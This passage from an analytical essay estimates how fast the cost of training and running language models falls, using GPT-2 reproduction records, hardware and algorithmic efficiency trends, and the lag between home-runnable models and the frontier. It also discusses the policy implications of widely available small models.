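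The record has fallen since. Karpathy's project page, *nanochat*, lists a run of 2.02 hours on 4 March 2026, which cost about $48. Most of the improvement since January came from switching to a different public collection of text. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, reports 1.65 hours ten days later, or $40 at the same rental price. In June CLS (2026) announced a further record, set by an automated research system. These are the newest runs in the table's series, but they reproduce a model so weak that Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener.

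Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware would have halved the cost over that time, so better training methods account for the remaining fivefold reduction, a factor of about 2.2 a year. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a low figure.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 corresponds to 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. V3 generally matched or beat the original GPT-4 on benchmarks 21 months after GPT-4's release, which gives the table's factor of 5. That factor is the least reliable of the four. If OpenAI's $100 million included other expenses and the final run cost half that, the factor drops to 3.4.

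Comparing chip hours avoids that problem but can exaggerate the rate of progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower ability that took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. V3 took one-eleventh as many chip hours. Meta had released Llama 3.1 five months earlier, so treating this gap as progress over time would imply that the chip hours needed fall by a factor of more than 300 a year.

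The difference came mostly from the two designs. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a small part of the network. It uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so Llama needed about 11 times as many operations. Meta could have used a mixture of experts too, since the idea was years old. The comparison shows how much two developers' methods can differ at one date, but it doesn't measure how fast the cost of training falls.

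### Hardware price-performance

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* tries to separate cheaper hardware from other causes of the fall in cost for an earlier reproduction of GPT-2, which Karpathy made in 2024 for $672. It attributes a factor of about 10 in the fall to hardware and a factor of 3 to using fewer operations. That leaves a factor of about 2.25 for other savings, such as keeping the chips busier.

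The hardware factor is probably too high. The calculation compares 420 trillion FLOP per second for $8 an hour in 2019 with 1,979 trillion for $3.44 in 2024. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion only if half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that it can skip. Otherwise, its peak is 989 trillion. Using that figure lowers the hardware factor to 5.5 over the five years and roughly doubles the unexplained remainder, to between 4 and 5.

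The same correction applies to Karpathy's January 2026 run. At $3 an hour for each H100, a dollar bought 6.3 times as much peak speed as in 2019, an increase of 1.30 times a year. The rest of the 590-fold fall in cost, about 94-fold, came from better methods, data and software, which works out to a factor of 1.9 a year, close to Heim's assumption.

Other recent estimates of the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance are similar. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses a factor of about 1.3, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses 1.35, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives an average of 1.5 over six decades. The cost of a fixed number of operations would take 26 years to fall a thousandfold at 1.3, and 17 years at 1.5. The lower estimates fit the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found in computing generally since the mid-2010s.

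These averages include some one-off gains. Chip designers sped up training by cutting the bits in each number from 32 to 16, and then to 8 for some steps. According to Pilz and colleagues, such specialisation raised price-performance up to tenfold. Designers can halve the bits only a few more times before the numbers become too imprecise to be useful.

### Rental prices and shortages

Small developers usually rent their chips, so the hourly rate matters more to them than the purchase price. Renting an H100 from the cloud company Lambda cost about $3.44 an hour in 2024, and Karpathy gives a rate of about $3 for early 2026. Two prices are too few to establish a market trend, but they suggest that the cost of renting the same chip fell by less than a factor of 1.1 a year. Most of the long-run gain in computing per dollar comes from renters moving to newer chips.

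Rental terms can affect the cost of training more than the date of the run. The *nanochat* page estimates that its $48 run would cost about $15, or about a third of the normal price, on "spot" machines, which are spare capacity that the provider may take back at any moment. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, it would take more than four years to deliver the same saving. A hobbyist can easily restart a two-hour run, but interruptions are a much bigger problem for a run that uses thousands of chips for months.

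Shortages can push prices up temporarily. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory and a specialised packaging step that joins them to the processor, and chip makers have struggled to get enough of both. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as data centres competed for supply. Expensive new chips also give cloud companies less reason to cut the rent on old ones.

A rise in rents sets back the price of a fixed *number of operations* by much longer than the price of a fixed *level of ability*. If rents doubled, the first price, which falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, would return to its level of 2.6 years earlier. The second, falling at GPT-2's rate of 2.5 a year, would go back by only nine months. A shortage could therefore delay small developers in crossing a compute threshold by years while hardly slowing the spread of abilities that already exist.

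### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary much more than those for hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, surveyed the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year, including their margins of error. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

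A common starting estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Ho co-wrote, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90 percent confidence interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

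The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. Big budgets and good methods tend to arrive together, so their effects are easy to confuse in a statistical model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to reduce this problem. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, F:

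C = k ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability a model gains from additional compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which Meta had trained in the same way. If b then rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of

e^(Δb/k).

With an average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297, the factor is about 6 a year. But small errors in k change the result a lot because k is in the exponent. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the full range is 1 to 50.

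The highest estimates, about 16- to 60-fold a year, come from a simpler method. The analyst picks a benchmark score, finds the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draws a line through the points. Ho points out that such lines often rest on a handful of models, and that one line implied 30,000-fold progress a year. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Many recent models reach high scores by "reasoning" at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

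Even so, this kind of estimate matters for small actors because it measures how quickly anyone can match an existing score, including developers who learn from a stronger model. A developer trying to build the first model at a new level has no stronger model to learn from, so methods that work for catching up may not advance the frontier as quickly.

For most purposes, a factor of 3 a year is a reasonable middle value, with 2 and 10 as low and high cases. Combined with 1.3 for hardware, it means the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year, or a thousandfold in about five years. In the low case, the annual factor is 2.6, the same as GPT-2's record, and a thousandfold fall takes just over seven years. In the high case, the factor is 13 and the same fall takes under three years. The larger models behind these estimates date from 2025 or earlier, so the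 estimates would not reflect any acceleration during 2026.

### Gains that need large training runs

A single annual factor may mislead if better methods help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. Most of the individual changes they tried cut compute by less than half, and the saving was about the same at every model size.

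The advantage gained by moving to the transformer, by contrast, kept growing with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, processes all the words of a training text at once, while its predecessor, the LSTM, reads them one after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

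A second change also mattered more in large runs. In 2022 researchers discovered that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. This wasted little compute in small experiments but a good deal in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, measured logarithmically, the two changes together account for 88 percent of the progress they could explain at the largest scale.

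The table shows how this affects the rate of progress between 2012 and 2023. The middle row comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which interpolates the same team's results.

| Training compute | Total gain from better methods, 2012–2023 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | about 20-fold | 1.3 |
| 10^18 FLOP | about 155-fold | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | about 3,360-fold | 2.1 |

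At the smallest scale, methods improved no faster than hardware. The costs of the GPT models are consistent with this pattern. Methods, data and software together reduced the cost by a factor of about 1.9 a year for GPT-2, 2.2 for GPT-3 and 3.8 for GPT-4, after allowing for cheaper chips. But these figures cover different years and different kinds of accounts, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

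The evidence at the largest scale is weak. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model near 10^22 FLOP. Ho notes that they extrapolated their curves about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, and calls this heroic. Gundlach's team also had few earlier studies to guide their tuning of large LSTMs, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Three changes that work at any size cut the compute needed for a small model by a combined factor of 3.5, while other methods, designed for large models, made small ones worse. In a newsletter about the same research, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that large developers therefore have an advantage in research as well as in training, because they can afford experiments big enough to show which ideas are worth pursuing. Josephson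 also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks developers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

Better data may help small developers more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using each combination of one year's published methods and one year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer methods reduced it only 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text. Large models can absorb much more text and may even perform worse if developers filter out too much.

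Their results also show why one should not simply multiply separate gains. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but moving from the 2019 methods and text to those of 2025 gave a saving of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, too, the savings from individual improvements multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements combined saved only 7.9-fold.

As hardware gets cheaper, small actors can afford larger training runs, so they are not permanently excluded from the gains that need scale. At $3 an hour, $2,500 rents an H100 for about 830 hours. At 40 percent of the chip's peak speed, that yields about 10^21 FLOP. A small firm's $50,000 buys about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the largest scale in the table. A firm with that budget can now benefit from the transformer about as much as a typical well-funded developer could in 2023.

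But the transformer can't make today's models cheaper to train, because they already use it. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. The cost of matching a 2026 model will keep falling quickly only if researchers find further improvements, and past rates measured against obsolete designs are a poor guide to how often they will.

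### Copying a model and making the first one

Matching an existing model is easier than creating the original. The copier knows the goal is achievable and can often use published methods. A copier can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, for about 3 percent of its training compute. This was possible only because Google had already trained BERT.

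The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much of the saving can come from copying ideas. Programmers compete to train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. In that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on identical hardware.

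Taken at face value, this is a factor of 6.5 a year. But the contest started from a design much like the 2019 original, so its early entrants could draw on five years of other people's research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and only 1.6 to ideas invented for the contest. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the 31-fold gain is a factor of about 1.6 a year, close to the estimates for small models in the table above. Some of the tricks may also work only for a model of this size.

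The price of a record-setting run excludes the work needed to achieve the record. At $24 an hour for the eight chips, 1.43 minutes of training costs 57 cents. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents can do some of this work, but they had not made it cheap by the middle of 2026. After spending more than $10,000 on trial runs, METR estimated that agents were better value than people only for budgets somewhere below $3,000.

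Machine time can also be expensive. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents working for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. They cut the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Even at the H100's lower rent of $3 an hour, those hours would cost $42,000, nearly as much as the original GPT-2 run.

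These omissions need not distort the *rate* of decline, since the $43,000 and $48 figures for GPT-2 both leave out experiments, but they matter for estimating what a particular buyer must pay. Someone who runs Karpathy's published code can match GPT-2 for about $50 because other people have already paid for the research. DeepSeek described V3's design publicly, but a firm reproducing it would still need the training data, as well as engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. When leading companies keep their methods secret, a copier has to rediscover them, so the price of the final training run is a poor guide to the full cost. Anyone who only wants to use V3 can avoid these costs because it is an open-weight model.

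## Running near-frontier models on a gaming computer

The closest modern parallel to the Altair's buyer is someone who buys a graphics card and runs an AI model at home, though this buyer gets far closer to the frontier. In 2025, a single gaming card could run models about as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

### Epoch AI's 2025 study

That estimate comes from a study that Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published in August 2025. They looked at Nvidia's RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090, which then cost just under $2,500, the hobbyist's whole budget. A card runs a model quickly only if the model fits in the card's own memory. The parameters take up most of the space, and the rest goes to the supporting software and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far.

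Somala and Emberson assumed that users round each parameter to about four bits, which takes 0.54 bytes on average. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs

14.6 (parameters) + 7.1 (cache) + 2.1 (software) = 23.8 gigabytes

and just fits into the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion parameters. This cache has room for roughly 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models averaged 20,000 tokens per answer by 2025, which would more than double the cache and reduce the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters.

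The researchers then compared the best open-weight models under these limits with the best models of any kind, using four measures.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
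| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For each measure, they plotted the record scores against release dates, fitted one straight line to the small models and another to the frontier, and took the average distance between the lines. On LM Arena, the line for small models rose 125 points a year and the line for frontier models rose 80, so the lag was shrinking by nearly seven months each year. That could not last long, because small models would soon overtake the frontier if it did.

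LM Arena also gives the longest lag, perhaps because developers train models to do well on the other benchmarks. Epoch thinks small open models are more likely to be tuned this way, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag on the benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters, may be an example. In April 2024 it scored 33 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 31 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But it was 74 points behind on LM Arena, so users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60 percent of the time.

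A user can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's main memory, which slows the answers, or by rounding its parameters more coarsely, which makes the answers worse. Epoch expects that allowing for either method would modestly shorten the estimated lag.

### The lag in 2026

The best open-weight models, regardless of size, were still only a few months behind the frontier in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a proprietary model first reached each major open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. This lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in November 2026 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December. These figures show no clear trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still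 the best open-weight model on 3 December, when its lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Its test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months.

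Tuning to benchmarks seems to hide part of the gap here too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

The leading open-weight models do not fit on a gaming card. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 19 RTX 5090s even at four bits per parameter. Epoch's 2026 scores allow a rough estimate of the lag for a model that does fit. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 with a score of 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. This estimate falls within the earlier range, but the margin of error on Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, so one comparison is not enough to tell whether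 the lag has changed since 2025.

A forecast by Osman (2026), who builds such systems, suggests a longer wait. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman expects that a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026, will fit on a single RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the frontier, the total lag would be nearly two years. Osman was thinking partly of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Such tasks may be a harder test of a small model than the exam questions in Epoch's study.

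The models have improved quickly even on unchanged hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Its score on a general index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. A model with 27 billion parameters, small enough for an RTX 4090, scored 46. The article compares the laptop's score of 47 with the 20 that Moore's law would predict, but the comparison is only suggestive because doubling the components on a chip doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in index points.

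*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measured the same trend by model size, using results for more than 5,000 open models. The number of parameters a model needed to score 35 percent on a set of six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. The results came from a public leaderboard that closed in February 2025, so this rate describes an earlier generation of models.

### Graphics card prices

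The hardware has become more expensive since Epoch's study. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, the RTX 5090's median price was $4,299 in June 2026. The lowest price in early September was $5,199, and by mid-month only third-party sellers remained online, asking $6,500 to $9,500. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, attributes part of the general rise in GPU prices to the cost of graphics memory. Schiesser (2026), in *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control*, found that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent in three months.

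The RTX 5090 became cheaper in November. PlayGround.ru's *GeForce RTX 5090 подешевела почти на 15% за месяц* reports that its price fell almost 15 percent in a month, while the price of a much cheaper 16-gigabyte card rose 22.7 percent. After a fall of that size, a card that had cost $5,199 would still be well beyond the hobbyist's budget.

A hobbyist who can't afford an RTX 5090 can buy a smaller card and run a smaller model. By Epoch's arithmetic, 16 gigabytes is enough for about 12 billion parameters, less than a third of the RTX 5090's limit. If the model size needed for a given ability still fell tenfold a year, the smaller card would be only about six months behind the larger one. Some users run larger models than Epoch's arithmetic allows. Sagrista Selles, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, describes Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters as trivial to run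 on common home computers, including those with a 16-gigabyte card.

### Why the lag is shorter than any hardware lag

Google's Gemma 2 27B, which fits on an RTX 4090, overtook the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena after one year. Waiting for a gaming card that could hold GPT-4 itself would take much longer. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, an estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. At four bits each, these would fill about 30 RTX 5090s. Nvidia increased the memory of its top gaming card by a third between the RTX 4090 in late 2022 and the RTX 5090 in early 2025. At that rate, a single card would have enough memory for GPT-4 in about 27 years. By comparison, computers as fast as ASCI Red took 13 to 16 years to fit a personal budget, and those as fast as the CDC 6600 took 26.

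The card's owner doesn't have to pay for training, the largest expense, because a company already has. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 27 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1. A developer who rented H100s at $3 an hour and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed would pay about $5 million. The finished parameters are a file of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around 20 minutes to download over ordinary broadband.

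Intel could not distribute the 8080 this way, because it had to manufacture a chip for every buyer. Software was the closest equivalent in the 1970s. Hobbyists copied Altair BASIC for the price of a tape, but they still needed a computer to run it. Today millions of people already own a suitable graphics card because they play games, and they can download a new model as soon as its developer publishes it.

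Distillation from larger models shortens the lag further. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. DeepSeek trained the same model on answers from its much larger R1, and in January 2025 the distilled model scored 62 percent, matching OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier. In May DeepSeek used the same method on a model with only 8 billion parameters, which scored 61 percent.

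Epoch also credits better gaming cards and the fast growth of open-weight training runs. But these help home users only if developers keep publishing their models, which is a commercial and political choice. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only over the internet, although it has released many other models openly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the main developers stopped releasing their models, home users would keep the ones they had, but the lag would grow by a month every month until someone else paid to train new ones.

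### Using a model over the internet

Most people don't need a graphics card, because they can pay a company for each token a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. On average, it fell by a factor of at least 3.3 per year, though the rate varied considerably between tasks.

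Puri compares GPT-4, which cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, with GPT-4.1, a model of at least similar ability that cost about one-fifteenth as much in 2025. That implies the price fell by a factor of 3.7 a year. But $120 was the price of the GPT-4 version that accepted long texts. The standard version cost $60, which lowers the factor to 2.6. Both figures are close to the estimates for training a model of fixed ability.

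By 2026, using an online model could cost less than the electricity to run a comparable one at home. Sagrista Selles paid $0.28 per million tokens written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47 on the laptop article's index, one point more than the best model for a gaming card. A card that writes 50 tokens a second and draws 500 watts would take 5.6 hours and 2.8 kilowatt-hours to write a million tokens, which costs about $0.47 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sagrista Selles suspects that DeepSeek's price is heavily subsidised, but data centres also use their chips more efficiently. Their chips can fetch a model's parameters from memory once and use them to write the next token for many customers, while a card with one user fetches them again for every token and leaves much of its computing power idle.

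The main reasons to own a machine are privacy and control. The owner's text never leaves the house, the model works without a connection, and no company can withdraw the model or close the owner's account. The owner can also fine-tune the model, including to remove its safeguards.

### Risks from small models

Puri, a researcher at RAND, a US policy research institute, argues that rules based on large amounts of computing miss the dangers of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri's study estimated how much computing power small open models would need to generate material similar to that in past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. Nearly all the campaigns were feasible on consumer hardware. Ten of Nvidia's old V100 chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any of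 them.

Lowering the limits on computing would not solve the problem. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or filtering spam, needs more computing than the harmful campaigns did. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop much legitimate research and business first.

The calculation shows only that a shortage of computing power would not stop an attacker, not that small models will cause many more attacks. Some of the original campaigns took place before such models existed, so a lack of computing power had not held them back. Puri also accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns, though the study cites some evidence that they are. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised faked images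 and voices only about 60 percent of the time.

The lag behind the frontier matters more for attacks that need greater skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model for such work in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same month, researchers used it to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's predecessor was already too large for one gaming card, so a hobbyist would probably have to rent a server to do the same, but the cost is within the hobbyist's budget.

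A company that runs its own model can watch for such use and close accounts, as OpenAI has done, but it can't do this for copies that people run themselves. Epoch concludes that any frontier ability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That may be too soon for models that run at home, given the private benchmarks and Osman's forecast. Epoch's conclusion also assumes that developers keep releasing their models.

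### What a home machine cannot do

People who own a copy of a model still depend on large developers for each new generation, because they cannot train the next one on a gaming computer. Epoch speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 16,000 years to perform that many operations, even if it had enough memory.

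A home user also can't run many copies at once. Each conversation needs its own cache, so an RTX 5090 holding a 27-billion-parameter model has room for only two conversations of 8,000 tokens. Newer designs with smaller caches, or shorter conversations, make room for more, but still only a few. Under the same assumptions, a thousand copies would take 500 cards. Even at the 2025 price, those would cost about $1.25 million, 25 times the small firm's budget.

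## Whether the frontier stays out of reach

When a home computer first matched the speed of a Cray-1 in the mid-1990s, Intel was about to build ASCI Red, which ran several thousand times as fast. One can emphasize the spread of older computing power or the advance of the frontier, and people disagree about AI in the same way. Any fixed level of training compute gets cheaper, but the leading developers also use more of it, and their spending is now growing fast enough to lengthen the frontier lag. How much that matters depends on whether a small actor has to match the leaders or only reach a level they passed years ago.

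### The access and performance effects

Both effects follow from the formula that Pilz and colleagues use for the performance an investment of i dollars buys, p = f_a(f_h(i)), once the hardware function f_h and the methods function f_a have a simple form. Let a dollar buy h operations, so that f_h(i) = h × i. Let better methods make each operation count for a times as much as it did at the start, so that f_a(b) = F(a × b), where F is a fixed rising curve. Then

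p = F(a × h × i).

Researchers call the product a × h × i effective compute. If hardware price-performance improves by a factor of g_h a year and algorithmic efficiency by g_a, then a × h grows by a factor of r = g_a × g_h each year.

An investor who wants the same performance t years later needs the same effective compute, so the cost falls from i to i / r^t. This is the access effect. An investor who keeps spending i gets r^t times as much effective compute and moves up the curve F, which is the performance effect. An improvement that reaches everyone multiplies each investor's effective compute by the same r^t, so the ratio between two investors' effective compute stays equal to the ratio of their budgets.

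The largest training run on record gives a realistic starting point. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On H100 chips at $3 an hour and 40 percent of peak speed, that would cost about $1 billion. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a new model every year, while three smaller buyers also have fixed budgets. With the middle value of r for a fixed level of ability, 3.9 a year, they would wait this long to match the leader's first model:

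| Buyer | Budget | Years to match the leader's first model | Leader's remaining advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized company | $10 million | 3.4 | 100-fold |
| Small firm | $50,000 | 7.3 | 20,000-fold |
| Hobbyist | $2,500 | 9.5 | 400,000-fold |

Pilz and colleagues describe the same sequence for a hypothetical "Capability X". The largest investor discovers it first, companies with moderate budgets reach it next, and individuals reach it last. As long as budgets stay fixed, the small firm in the table remains 7.3 years behind.

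### How fast the gap is widening

The leaders' budgets are growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 and that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Chip performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. That rate is near the top of the range of earlier estimates, and most of the gain came in a single jump when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips after mid-2024.

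With frontier spending growing by a factor g of 3.5 a year, the earlier formula for the growth of the frontier lag, ln(g)/ln(r), gives these results:

| What the small actor wants to match | Annual cost factor r | Growth in the lag, years per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations, lower hardware estimate | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Number of operations, Epoch's recent estimate | 1.49 | 3.1 |
| Level of ability, low case | 2.6 | 1.3 |
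| Level of ability, middle case | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Level of ability, high case | 13 | 0.5 |

In the middle case, a small actor needs 1.9 years to match one year of progress at the frontier. If the leader in the example raised its budget at this rate for three years, it would spend $43 billion on a model, and the small firm would match that model after ten years instead of 7.3.

Company accounts show similar growth. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

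Most of that money does not go into the final training run. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has stated its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. One reply pointed out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released this year, so the largest could have used more. At the rental prices above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million, or half a percent of Anthropic's current annual spending on computing.

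The most capable model is also not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that companies now use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods. A small actor trying to match the best models may therefore need fewer operations than the record suggests, but would have to learn the results of those experiments.

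The growth in spending can't last. A $1 billion budget that grows by a factor of 3.5 a year passes $1 trillion in five and a half years. Training runs have also been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers can keep increasing training compute as quickly only by using more chips. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and Epoch AI expects the leading companies to be tied more closely to that rate once they use a larger share of the world's supply.

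Slower growth in frontier training compute would not close the gap. If compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while chips improved by a factor of 1.49, spending would still rise by a factor of 1.7. Each year, the lag in reaching a given number of operations would then lengthen by 1.3 years, and the lag in reaching a given level of ability by 0.4 years. The lag stops growing only when the leaders stop raising their budgets, and even then it doesn't shrink unless r rises.

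### The case for convergence

A constant or growing lag would matter little if the best model were barely better than one from years before. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts this. "Meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget. Gundlach also led the study of old and new training methods discussed earlier.

The argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For models of the best size for their budget, the paper uses this relation between loss and training compute C:

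L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each further improvement also costs more than the last. Write A for 1070 and α for 0.155. If both developers start with compute C0 and only the leader's spending grows, by a factor of g_i a year, the gap after t years is

ΔL = A × C0^(−α) × [(g_a × g_h)^(−αt) − (g_a × g_h × g_i)^(−αt)]

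Both terms in the square brackets shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. It is widest at

t = ln[ln(g_a × g_h × g_i) / ln(g_a × g_h)] / (α × ln(g_i))

Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year methods improve 2.8-fold, hardware improves 1.4-fold and the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold. The small developer has $1,000, enough for 10^20 FLOP. With these values, the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The years are counted from when the small budget was last enough to train a leading model, which for $1,000 was about 2017.

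The gap hardly changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years, because by then the leader gains little from additional compute. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the gap peaks at about ten years but still closes. The gap in benchmark scores also starts small, grows large, and then disappears as both models approach the highest possible score. The leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

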